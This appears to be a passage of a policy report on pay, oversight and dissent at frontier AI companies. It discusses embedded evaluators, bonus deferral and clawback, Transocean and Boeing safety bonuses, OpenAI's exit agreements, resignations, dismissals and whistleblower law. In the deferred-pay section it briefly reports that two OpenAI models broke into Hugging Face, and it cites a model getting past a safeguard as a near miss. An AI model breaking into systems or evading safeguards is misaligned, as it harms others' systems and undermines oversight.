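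The review shows that an evaluator can withhold praise even when the company needs their approval. It doesn't prove that outside employment affected the review, because an evaluator with shares in Anthropic might have written the same one.

Embedded evaluators can also be limited in what they publish. METR's team for its study of Anthropic's pace of progress was equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

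That is a legitimate concern, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could advance dangerous capabilities elsewhere. Secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An outside body, such as a government institute, could check the full version in confidence.

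Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The May review counts against the idea that friendships have silenced METR, but the points about its size and authority stand.

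Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation but does not pay METR, and Accenture's evaluation operation may soon be far larger than METR, largely because it has more money. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share is an average of at least $200 million a year, while METR's payroll would be $17.5 million a year if all 35 staff earned $500,000. Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has reasons beyond this contract to stay on good terms with AI companies.

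A shared fund would weaken the link between a critical report and the evaluator's income. Companies would pay into it according to their size, and an independent board would assign evaluators, so a company couldn't respond to a critical report by hiring a different evaluator. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

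Better funding still wouldn't give evaluators a say over releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Transluce's terms let it take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee, but not delay a model's release.

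## Deferred pay and safety bonuses in other hazardous industries

An AI company could pay the managers who approve its releases as much as it does now, but change the form of the pay so that they lose money if a decision turns out badly. Banks have done this since the 2008 financial crisis. An oil-drilling contractor, an aircraft maker and a software company have also tied executives' bonuses to safety or security.

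### Deferral and clawback in British banks

A bank that pays a trader's whole bonus at the end of the year may be paying for profits that turn into losses two years later. With deferral, the bank holds back part of the bonus for several years and can reduce it if the trader's decisions caused harm. The bank can also demand back money it has already paid, which is called clawback, but this is harder because the trader may have spent the money or may fight the demand in court.

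Britain acted on bankers' bonuses before the United States and the rest of the European Union. Its 2010 Remuneration Code made banks defer at least half of bonuses for at least three years and attach performance conditions to them, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016).

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared British banks with other British companies before and after the Code. Systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system, rose in both groups after 2010, but less at the banks. To use invented numbers, if a risk score rose from 10 to 12 at the banks and from 10 to 15 at the other companies, the estimated effect of the Code would be a reduction of 3, even though the banks became riskier. The study's estimate may also include the effects of other changes that applied only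 to banks, such as the stricter capital rules that followed the crisis.

*Regulation of Executive Compensation* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2016), an earlier version of the study, found that banks deferred more of their bonuses, but the deferred part came to depend less on performance. So it is hard to be sure that banks took less risk because their executives had more to lose.

The Code may also have led some chief executives to leave their banks. After 2010, chief executives of British banks were more likely than those of other British companies to leave without being forced out. The earlier version found the same difference between British and American banks. Frontier researchers could move to several rich rivals, so an AI company that deferred their pay while its competitors paid immediately would probably lose people too.

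A new employer can even reimburse an employee for the penalty. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the company hired a chief financial officer in 2025 and paid him $7 million in cash to offset shares his previous employer had clawed back. Companies that reportedly offer a single AI researcher $250 million could easily do the same. For clawbacks to work in AI, there would need to be a rule against such payments or an industry-wide agreement to honour other companies' penalties.

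### Why Britain loosened the rules

In October 2025 British regulators cut the longest wait for a senior banker's full bonus from eight years to four. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. Senior managers can now receive the deferred part in yearly instalments from the first year, whereas some previously had to wait until the third.

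For example, the bank defers £468,000 of a £1 million bonus and pays out £117,000 at the end of each of the next four years. The regulators found that less than half of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within three years, and 70% within four. So more than a fifth emerged in the fourth year, when the bank would have only £117,000 of the original bonus left to withhold, and 30% emerged after it would have paid everything. The bank can still freeze payments during an investigation, cut the person's later bonuses or try to claw money back.

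The regulators accepted this risk partly because most other countries have shorter deferral periods and British banks have to compete for staff. Sam Woods, who runs the Prudential Regulation Authority, said the new rules would "cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures" that contributed to the crisis, as FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years* (2025) reports. If only one country imposed long deferral on AI companies, it would face the same pressure, and its researchers are probably at least as mobile as bankers.

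### Caps on bonuses

From 2014 the European Union also capped bankers' bonuses at the level of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, found no evidence that the banks most affected became safer, and several of their measures suggest that risk increased. Banks had raised fixed pay to make up for smaller bonuses, which may have worked like insurance, because an executive with a higher guaranteed salary has less to lose from a gamble that fails.

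Britain dropped its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, while the EU kept its own. *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports a comparison of British and EU banks. British banks borrowed more relative to their capital, and their shares moved more with the market, but their risk of extreme losses did not rise significantly. Extreme losses are rare, so the short period since 2023 provides little evidence about them.

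De Angelis and colleagues also found that total pay for top managers at British banks rose by about 17% relative to EU banks in 2024, without any gain in the banks' value to shareholders. They suspect that the cap had restrained banks from bidding against one another for staff. A legal cap might also restrain such bidding among AI companies.

A bonus cap makes pay depend less on the company's success, but it also leaves less to withhold after an accident. If a regulator counted Anthropic's average share award of $830,000 as a bonus and capped it at 100% of cash pay, which averages $450,000, the company could comply by paying $640,000 in cash and $640,000 in shares. Total pay would stay the same, and half of it would no longer depend on the share price, compared with about a third now. That would suit a safety evaluator, but for an executive who approves releases, it may be better to keep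 a large part of the pay at risk and make it depend on safety.

### Transocean's bonus for 2010

Executives can receive a safety bonus every year for a good safety score, before anyone knows whether a disaster will follow. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. Transocean later told shareholders that by its own measures it had achieved the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", and its executives received part of their safety bonus.

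Safety made up a quarter of each Transocean executive's target bonus. The company calculated the safety score from two equally weighted measures, according to the explanation it gave after the US stock-market regulator demanded one (Transocean, 2011).

| Measure | Target | Result in 2010 | Payout by formula | Payout after the board's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries and deaths per 200,000 hours worked | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
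| Severity points per 200,000 hours worked | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Average | | | 115% | 67.4% |

Neither measure gave much weight to the explosion. The injury rate counts a death as one incident, the same as any injury that needs more than minor first aid. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours that year, so the rate of 0.74 implies about 150 incidents. The severity measure assigned 30 points to a potential death and 1 point to a potential injury that needed only first aid. If each of the nine employees' deaths counted separately, they added 270 of the fleet's 7,133 points, less than 4%. Each rig's managers also scored its incidents themselves, although the company reviewed the scores.

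A low injury rate is weak evidence of a low blowout risk. A crew can avoid falls and crushed fingers all year and still misread the pressure in a well. Injuries happen often enough to count, but blowouts are so rare that most companies record none in most years. The same multitask problem arises if a company rewards its AI safety teams for how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

The board's pay committee could overrule the formula. It cancelled the executives' entire bonuses for 2009, when four employees died, but for 2010, when nine died, it cancelled only the injury half of the safety component, as the chief executive had recommended. The executives received 44.8% of their target bonuses for 2010. About 17 percentage points of that came from safety and the rest from installing new business software, since they earned nothing on the financial measures.

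Fortune (2011) puts the bonuses of Transocean's top five executives at $898,282 in total. After several days of bad publicity, the executives promised to give more than $250,000 of it to a fund for the families of the 11 dead (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*). Because the donation was voluntary, it was not a clawback. The chief executive's cash bonus was only $374,062 of a package worth $5.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011).

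### Boeing and Microsoft since 2024

Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight on 5 January 2024. As Dunshee (2024) explains in *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes*, operational results had counted for 25% of the bonus score in the commercial aircraft division. For 2024 Boeing raised this to 60% and counted only quality and safety measures, such as how much work mechanics had to redo. It also cut senior executives' new share awards by about 22%, matching the fall in its share price since the accident.

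Part of the long-term award depended instead on executives completing two tasks by the end of 2024. They had to survey the company's safety culture and set limits that determine when a safety problem must stop an aircraft from moving along the production line. They would lose a quarter of that part of the award if they finished in 2025, and all of it if they finished later. Executives control whether they finish such tasks, and a board can check the date, but finishing a survey doesn't necessarily make any aircraft safer.

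Boeing's 2024 scheme reduced pay. The commercial aircraft division scored 0%, so it apparently earned nothing for safety and quality. The departing chief executive got no annual bonus, and the top executives in the scheme received an average of 14% of their targets, according to the company's *2025 Investor Update* (2025).

The 60% weight lasted one year. In 2025 Boeing moved to a single score for the whole company, with 80% for financial results and 20% for safety and "execution", which includes progress on new aircraft. If Boeing scored 150% on finance and zero on safety and execution, it would still pay 120% of target. For the new chief executive, the safety and execution part was worth $600,000 at target, less than 3% of a $22 million package. Boeing paid 131% of target for 2025 and reported that it had reduced rework by 60%. There is little reason to credit the bonus for that improvement,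 because it came after Boeing had cut the weight on safety, and the US aviation regulator was also supervising production closely.

Microsoft, which develops AI models, linked pay to cybersecurity after hackers repeatedly broke into its systems. Since July 2024, a third of each senior leader's individual performance score has depended on security. HR Brew (2024) reports that Microsoft also made security part of all employees' reviews. The board judges the leaders with advice from an independent outsider, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft set to dock bosses' pay*. Better security should make it harder to steal AI models, but a security score doesn't cover what the models might do.

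Before the new formula took effect, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the break-ins. He received $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million (Fortune, 2024). His total pay for the year still rose to more than $79 million, from $48.5 million the year before (GeekWire), so the cut removed about 6% of what he would otherwise have received.

### Whether pay at risk could deter an AI catastrophe

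Deferred pay deters a harmful decision only if the harm appears before the payment is due, someone can trace the harm to the decision, and people are still alive to collect the money. Bank losses often meet these conditions, but an AI catastrophe might not meet any of them.

The delay between AI research and its effects can be weeks or years. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face within weeks of pre-release tests on one of them, so even a one-year deferral would have covered the decisions involved. But researchers developed learning from human feedback in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later, after a four-year deferral would have ended. With longer deferral, more of the people taking the jobs would be optimists about AI, because people who expect it to cause a catastrophe within ten years place little value on money due in ten years.

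Tracing the harm is even harder, because hundreds of people contribute to a model and methods spread between companies. The company that has an accident may have learned the crucial technique from a rival. An employer could cancel everyone's deferred pay after a serious accident, but that would barely affect an individual researcher's choices. If a researcher with $1 million in deferred pay takes a shortcut that raises the chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points, the researcher's expected loss is $100. If an executive with $20 million in deferred pay approves a release that raises the chance by two percentage points, the executive's expected loss is $400,000. Deferral therefore makes more sense for the few people who approve large training runs and releases than for researchers in general.

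A company can't withhold deferred pay after an accident that kills everyone. Even a smaller disaster could bankrupt the company or do far more damage than any salary could cover. An executive with $5 million in deferred pay loses at most $5 million, whether the accident kills ten people or ten million.

Deterring rare disasters also requires very large penalties. If a decision would earn an executive an extra $1 million and has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the executive must stand to lose more than $100 million for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. If the same decision has a 20% chance of causing a smaller incident that the board would notice, the figure falls to $5 million. This favors basing penalties on smaller incidents and near misses, such as a model that gets past one safeguard before another stops it.

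### Near misses and the incentive to hide them

People who lose money for every near miss they report will report fewer. If each report costs a manager $20,000 and an unreported near miss has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $200,000 to make reporting the better financial choice. Transocean's rig managers could improve their figures without hiding an incident, by giving it a lower severity score and hoping the company's reviewers agreed.

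The number of safety reports is also a poor measure of danger. Boeing encouraged employees to raise safety concerns through its internal channel, and it received over 500% more reports in the first two months of 2024 than a year earlier. Boeing presents this as progress, and it probably was, because the faults existed whether or not anyone reported them. Rewarding executives for fewer reports would have penalized them for listening to their staff, while rewarding them for more would bring in many trivial ones.

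An AI company could instead leave people's pay alone when they report a problem promptly, and take deferred pay from anyone who conceals one. Executives' bonuses could depend on how quickly the company fixes serious problems, and on how many of them outsiders find before its own staff do. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could supply that count. But their findings would then reduce the pay of the executives who decide how much access the evaluators get, so the company would have to let someone else set the terms of access.

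## The cost of refusing, objecting and leaving

A researcher who thinks a project is too dangerous can refuse to work on it, criticise the company or resign. Most American employers can dismiss someone for refusing a lawful task, and even a tolerant manager may give the next interesting project to somebody else. The company can also stop telling critics about its newest models, and a safety researcher can do little to make a model safer without knowing about it.

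Someone who resigns loses that access completely, along with the salary and any unvested shares. An Anthropic employee who leaves halfway through a four-year award of average size gives up about $1.7 million at the original share price. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, a common American work visa for specialists, normally has 60 days to find another sponsor. Former staff must still keep the company's secrets, so they may be unable to explain why they left.

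### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing their vested equity. That May, the news site Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and not to tell anyone about the promise. If they refused to sign, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

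Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat could silence people even if the company never carried it out. If a departing employee with $3 million in vested equity saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel it, refusing to sign the agreement would cost them $300,000 in expectation. Because people who signed couldn't mention the agreement, new recruits didn't know about it when they compared job offers.

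The agreements might not have held up in court, because in 2023 the US labour board had ruled against exit agreements that forbid criticism of an employer or discussion of the agreement itself. But that ruling is based on employees' right to organise, which supervisors mostly lack, and few people want to risk most of their savings on a legal challenge.

OpenAI backed down within about a week, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

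Criticism can still cost former employees money if they own shares they can't sell. Fortune (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher named Ho who was trying not to think about his locked-up equity. Until he can sell it, anything that lowers OpenAI's value also makes him poorer.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 over the company's race with OpenAI, before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining at the two companies. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Mills (2026) in a *Scoop* interview the next day that shares there start to vest after six.

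The size of Coxon's award isn't public. If it was average for Anthropic and vested evenly, he would have received about $415,000 in shares by staying two more months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He did keep shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which might benefit from bad news about Anthropic, but he had criticised both companies in the same post.

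Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it might, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate under so much pressure but, as Stanciuc points out, did not call it fake. He didn't think private companies should decide on their own to build such systems, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

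Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building. Staff can agree with a critic fairly safely when the chief executive shares the critic's worries, but that doesn't mean they could safely refuse to train the next model.

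Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's calculation 28 times as many as Jan Leike's had when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. The publicity did not visibly slow Anthropic down. METR found in a study that autumn that the company was still speeding up.

Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is hard to know whether leaving is the best way to object. A person can resign from a company in protest only once, and Coxon did so before he had seen Anthropic break any promise. If he had stayed, he might have left later with stronger evidence. But in the meantime he would have kept making models more capable and owned shares that gave him a reason to keep quiet.

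### The power of scarce researchers

Some researchers are so hard to replace that they can object without leaving. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that a small group of them has "enormous leverage" over their employers. They have favourable vesting schedules and can criticise the race to build AI on social media. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

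Curi gives several examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI staff say they helped shift the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's negotiations with the Pentagon.

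It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company bases its positions on what it sees in its technology and how fast the technology is advancing. Executives were also responding to a political backlash and a series of safety incidents. Much of Curi's evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom have reasons to exaggerate. Staff may want credit for a change, and one source close to the administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

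The examples are also about lobbying, donations and contracts, where a company loses little by giving way. Brockman's $25 million is about half of what Anthropic spent per day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Curi describes no case in which researchers stopped a training run.

Leverage also depends on what other employers would pay for the same skills. A pretraining researcher with three rival offers can threaten to leave, and the company will listen, but a specialist in deception by AI systems has fewer such offers. The people with the most power to object therefore tend to be those who contribute most to capabilities, and if they do leave for a rival, they take their knowledge with them.

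### Dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. At least two of them worked on safety and alignment. The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Journal's report that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with that organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

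All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that the company let him say so. OpenAI's statement does not connect the dismissals to these posts. A company with dangerous models has good reason to punish leaks, since a leaked training method could help a less careful developer.

Outsiders can't easily judge a case like this, because a company that wanted to get rid of a critic would look for a broken rule, and an employee who had broken one might still believe the company was retaliating. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the company told him he would have received just a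 warning if he had not written a memo about its security, as thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

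Companies can also respond to criticism without dismissing anyone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which, after staff on a safety or ethics team speak out, the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The critics' colleagues lose their team too, which gives them a reason to discourage future complaints.

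Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know what is allowed. A researcher who wants to ask an outside expert about a worrying result may say nothing. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators should help, because they let some outsiders see confidential material with the company's permission.

### What whistleblower law covers

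California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids companies to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects these employees when they report that a company has violated it. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their response.

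If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the two sides give different reasons for the same decision.

But the law leaves large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher who notices something strange during training may not qualify. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not to journalists or nonprofit evaluators. So it probably would not protect a researcher who gave confidential results to an outside safety organisation.

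Whistleblower protection would have given Coxon little help either, because he objected to a race that no law forbids and had not seen Anthropic cut corners. It is for people who have found a particular danger or violation, while many worried researchers think the whole enterprise is too dangerous.

In June 2024, current and former AI company staff published an open letter asking companies to accept public criticism and not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. That would protect more warnings, but it would also leave each employee to decide when the channels had failed. A simple improvement would be to extend SB 53 to all technical staff and to protect reports to government AI institutes. The institutes can judge technical evidence better than most attorneys general and already know how to handle confidential material.

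### If one researcher leaves

A resignation reduces capability research only if the company doesn't fully replace the person. Economists can estimate the effect from supply and demand:

fall in employment per resignation = demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which companies cut their research staff when pay rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the same pay rise increases the number of people willing to do the work. If demand elasticity is 1 and supply elasticity is 0.5, each resignation reduces employment by 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67 of a person.

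Suppose three of 1,000 capability researchers quit the field, and companies raise pay to replace them. Suppose also that each 1% rise in pay attracts five more people to the work and reduces the number companies want to employ by ten. Pay would then rise by 0.2%, which would attract about one replacement, and companies would do without the other two researchers.

Nobody has measured these elasticities for frontier researchers, and the result depends heavily on them.

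| Situation | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Fall per resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Very few people have the skill | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Many qualified people are waiting | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Companies hardly react to higher pay | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| The number of jobs is fixed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A demand elasticity of 1 is probably too high for the frontier companies. They spend much more on computing than on staff, so a small pay rise won't reduce their hiring much. The supply of researchers is likely to be tight at first and to loosen over the years as new people learn the work. A resignation may therefore matter most in its first year or two, but that effect could still be important if companies are close to automating AI research.

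The formula also assumes that researchers are interchangeable and that companies compete freely on pay. It measures employment, but the real concern is progress. A company with a fixed number of jobs might replace a top researcher with someone nine-tenths as good, which would slow progress slightly without reducing employment. If it gave the work to AI agents instead, employment would fall by one person, but progress might barely slow.

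A more serious objection is that the replacement may care less about safety. Suppose every capability researcher does 100 units of harm, but a worried one prevents some of it by reporting problems and insisting on tests, while replacements prevent none. If employment falls by 0.67 when the worried researcher leaves, the remaining third of a replacement does 33 units of harm, so leaving is better if the worried researcher was preventing fewer than 67 units. If employment falls by only 0.29, leaving is better only if they were preventing fewer than 29.

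The Swiss experiments on immoral work support the objection up to a point, since scrupulous workers were more willing than others to give up pay for a better outcome. But a pretraining researcher would have to prevent a large share of the harm to justify staying, and one employee has little influence over how fast a company moves. The calculation is different for someone whose job adds little to capabilities. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about the risks of AI for a philanthropic funder, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses whether people focused on safety should work at frontier companies. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he spoke only for himself. Carlsmith's decision to join and Coxon's to leave could both be right,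 because Carlsmith's job shapes how models behave, while Coxon's made them more capable.

### Vesting, exit funds and non-competes

Companies could make leaving cheaper by letting shares vest every month from the first day. With an average award, Coxon would then have kept about $277,000 in shares after four months. But a former employee who can't sell the shares still has a reason not to criticise the company, so it would be better to include a right to sell them back to the company at the latest price.

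Earlier vesting also makes it easier to leave for a rival, which does nothing to slow capability research. A company could avoid this by letting shares keep vesting after departure only for people who move to a university, nonprofit or government. Some Wall Street banks already offer similar terms to staff who enter public service. Paying in cash would be better, because a new government evaluator would then not own shares in the company under evaluation. A frontier company might agree to this for a few safety staff, but it has little reason to subsidise the departure of its best pretraining researchers.

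An outside fund could pay people who leave. It couldn't afford to replace every forfeited award, but it could cover living costs, legal advice and help with a visa. Some of the money would go to people who would have left anyway. If a fund gave 20 people $300,000 each, and 15 of them would have left without it, it would spend $6 million to bring about five departures, or $1.2 million for each. Many senior researchers are rich enough not to need help. The best candidates are recent hires and people with families or visa concerns, especially if they have evidence the public should see. Legal advice would probably do the most for the least money, because it can help someone speak without breaking a contract.

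Non-compete terms bar former staff from working for rivals. They matter less in California, where courts won't enforce them, than in Britain, where Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff from joining competitors for up to a year on full pay. Banning them would help researchers change jobs, but it would also help companies acquire rivals' training methods by hiring their staff. A paid year away from rivals could even help someone who wants to stop advancing capabilities, if the contract lets them work for a nonprofit, university or government. A regulator could require that exception without changing the rest of the restriction.

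### Pledges that wait for enough people

Some researchers would give up their pay to slow AI down but see no point in doing it alone. A conditional pledge could help them. Each person promises to stop capability work if, say, 40 colleagues of similar seniority promise the same. A trusted outsider keeps the names secret until enough people have signed. If too few do, nobody has to act and the company never learns who signed.

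This removes the fear of making a useless sacrifice, and a pledge that covers several companies also weakens the argument that a rival will go faster. But researchers would still be tempted to let others make the sacrifice. With the elasticities of 1 and 0.5, if half of all capability researchers withdrew at once, employment would fall by 37%, and pay for those who remained would rise by 59%. The elasticities surely wouldn't stay the same after such a shock, but the companies would offer a great deal of money to anyone willing to break the pledge.

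It would also be hard to enforce. A court is unlikely to make someone stop working, so the main penalty would be the loss of colleagues' respect. The July statement's 1,134 initial signatures show that many frontier employees will take a joint public position, but the statement didn't ask any of them to stop work. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions. It is less clear that the law protects employees who refuse to build something because it might endanger the public, and the law mostly excludes supervisors.

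A narrower promise would require less of researchers. For example, they could agree not to start a larger training run until an outside evaluator has tested the previous model, and otherwise carry on with their jobs. The company could dismiss them for refusing, but losing 40 of its best pretraining researchers on the same day would probably delay the run longer than the test would.
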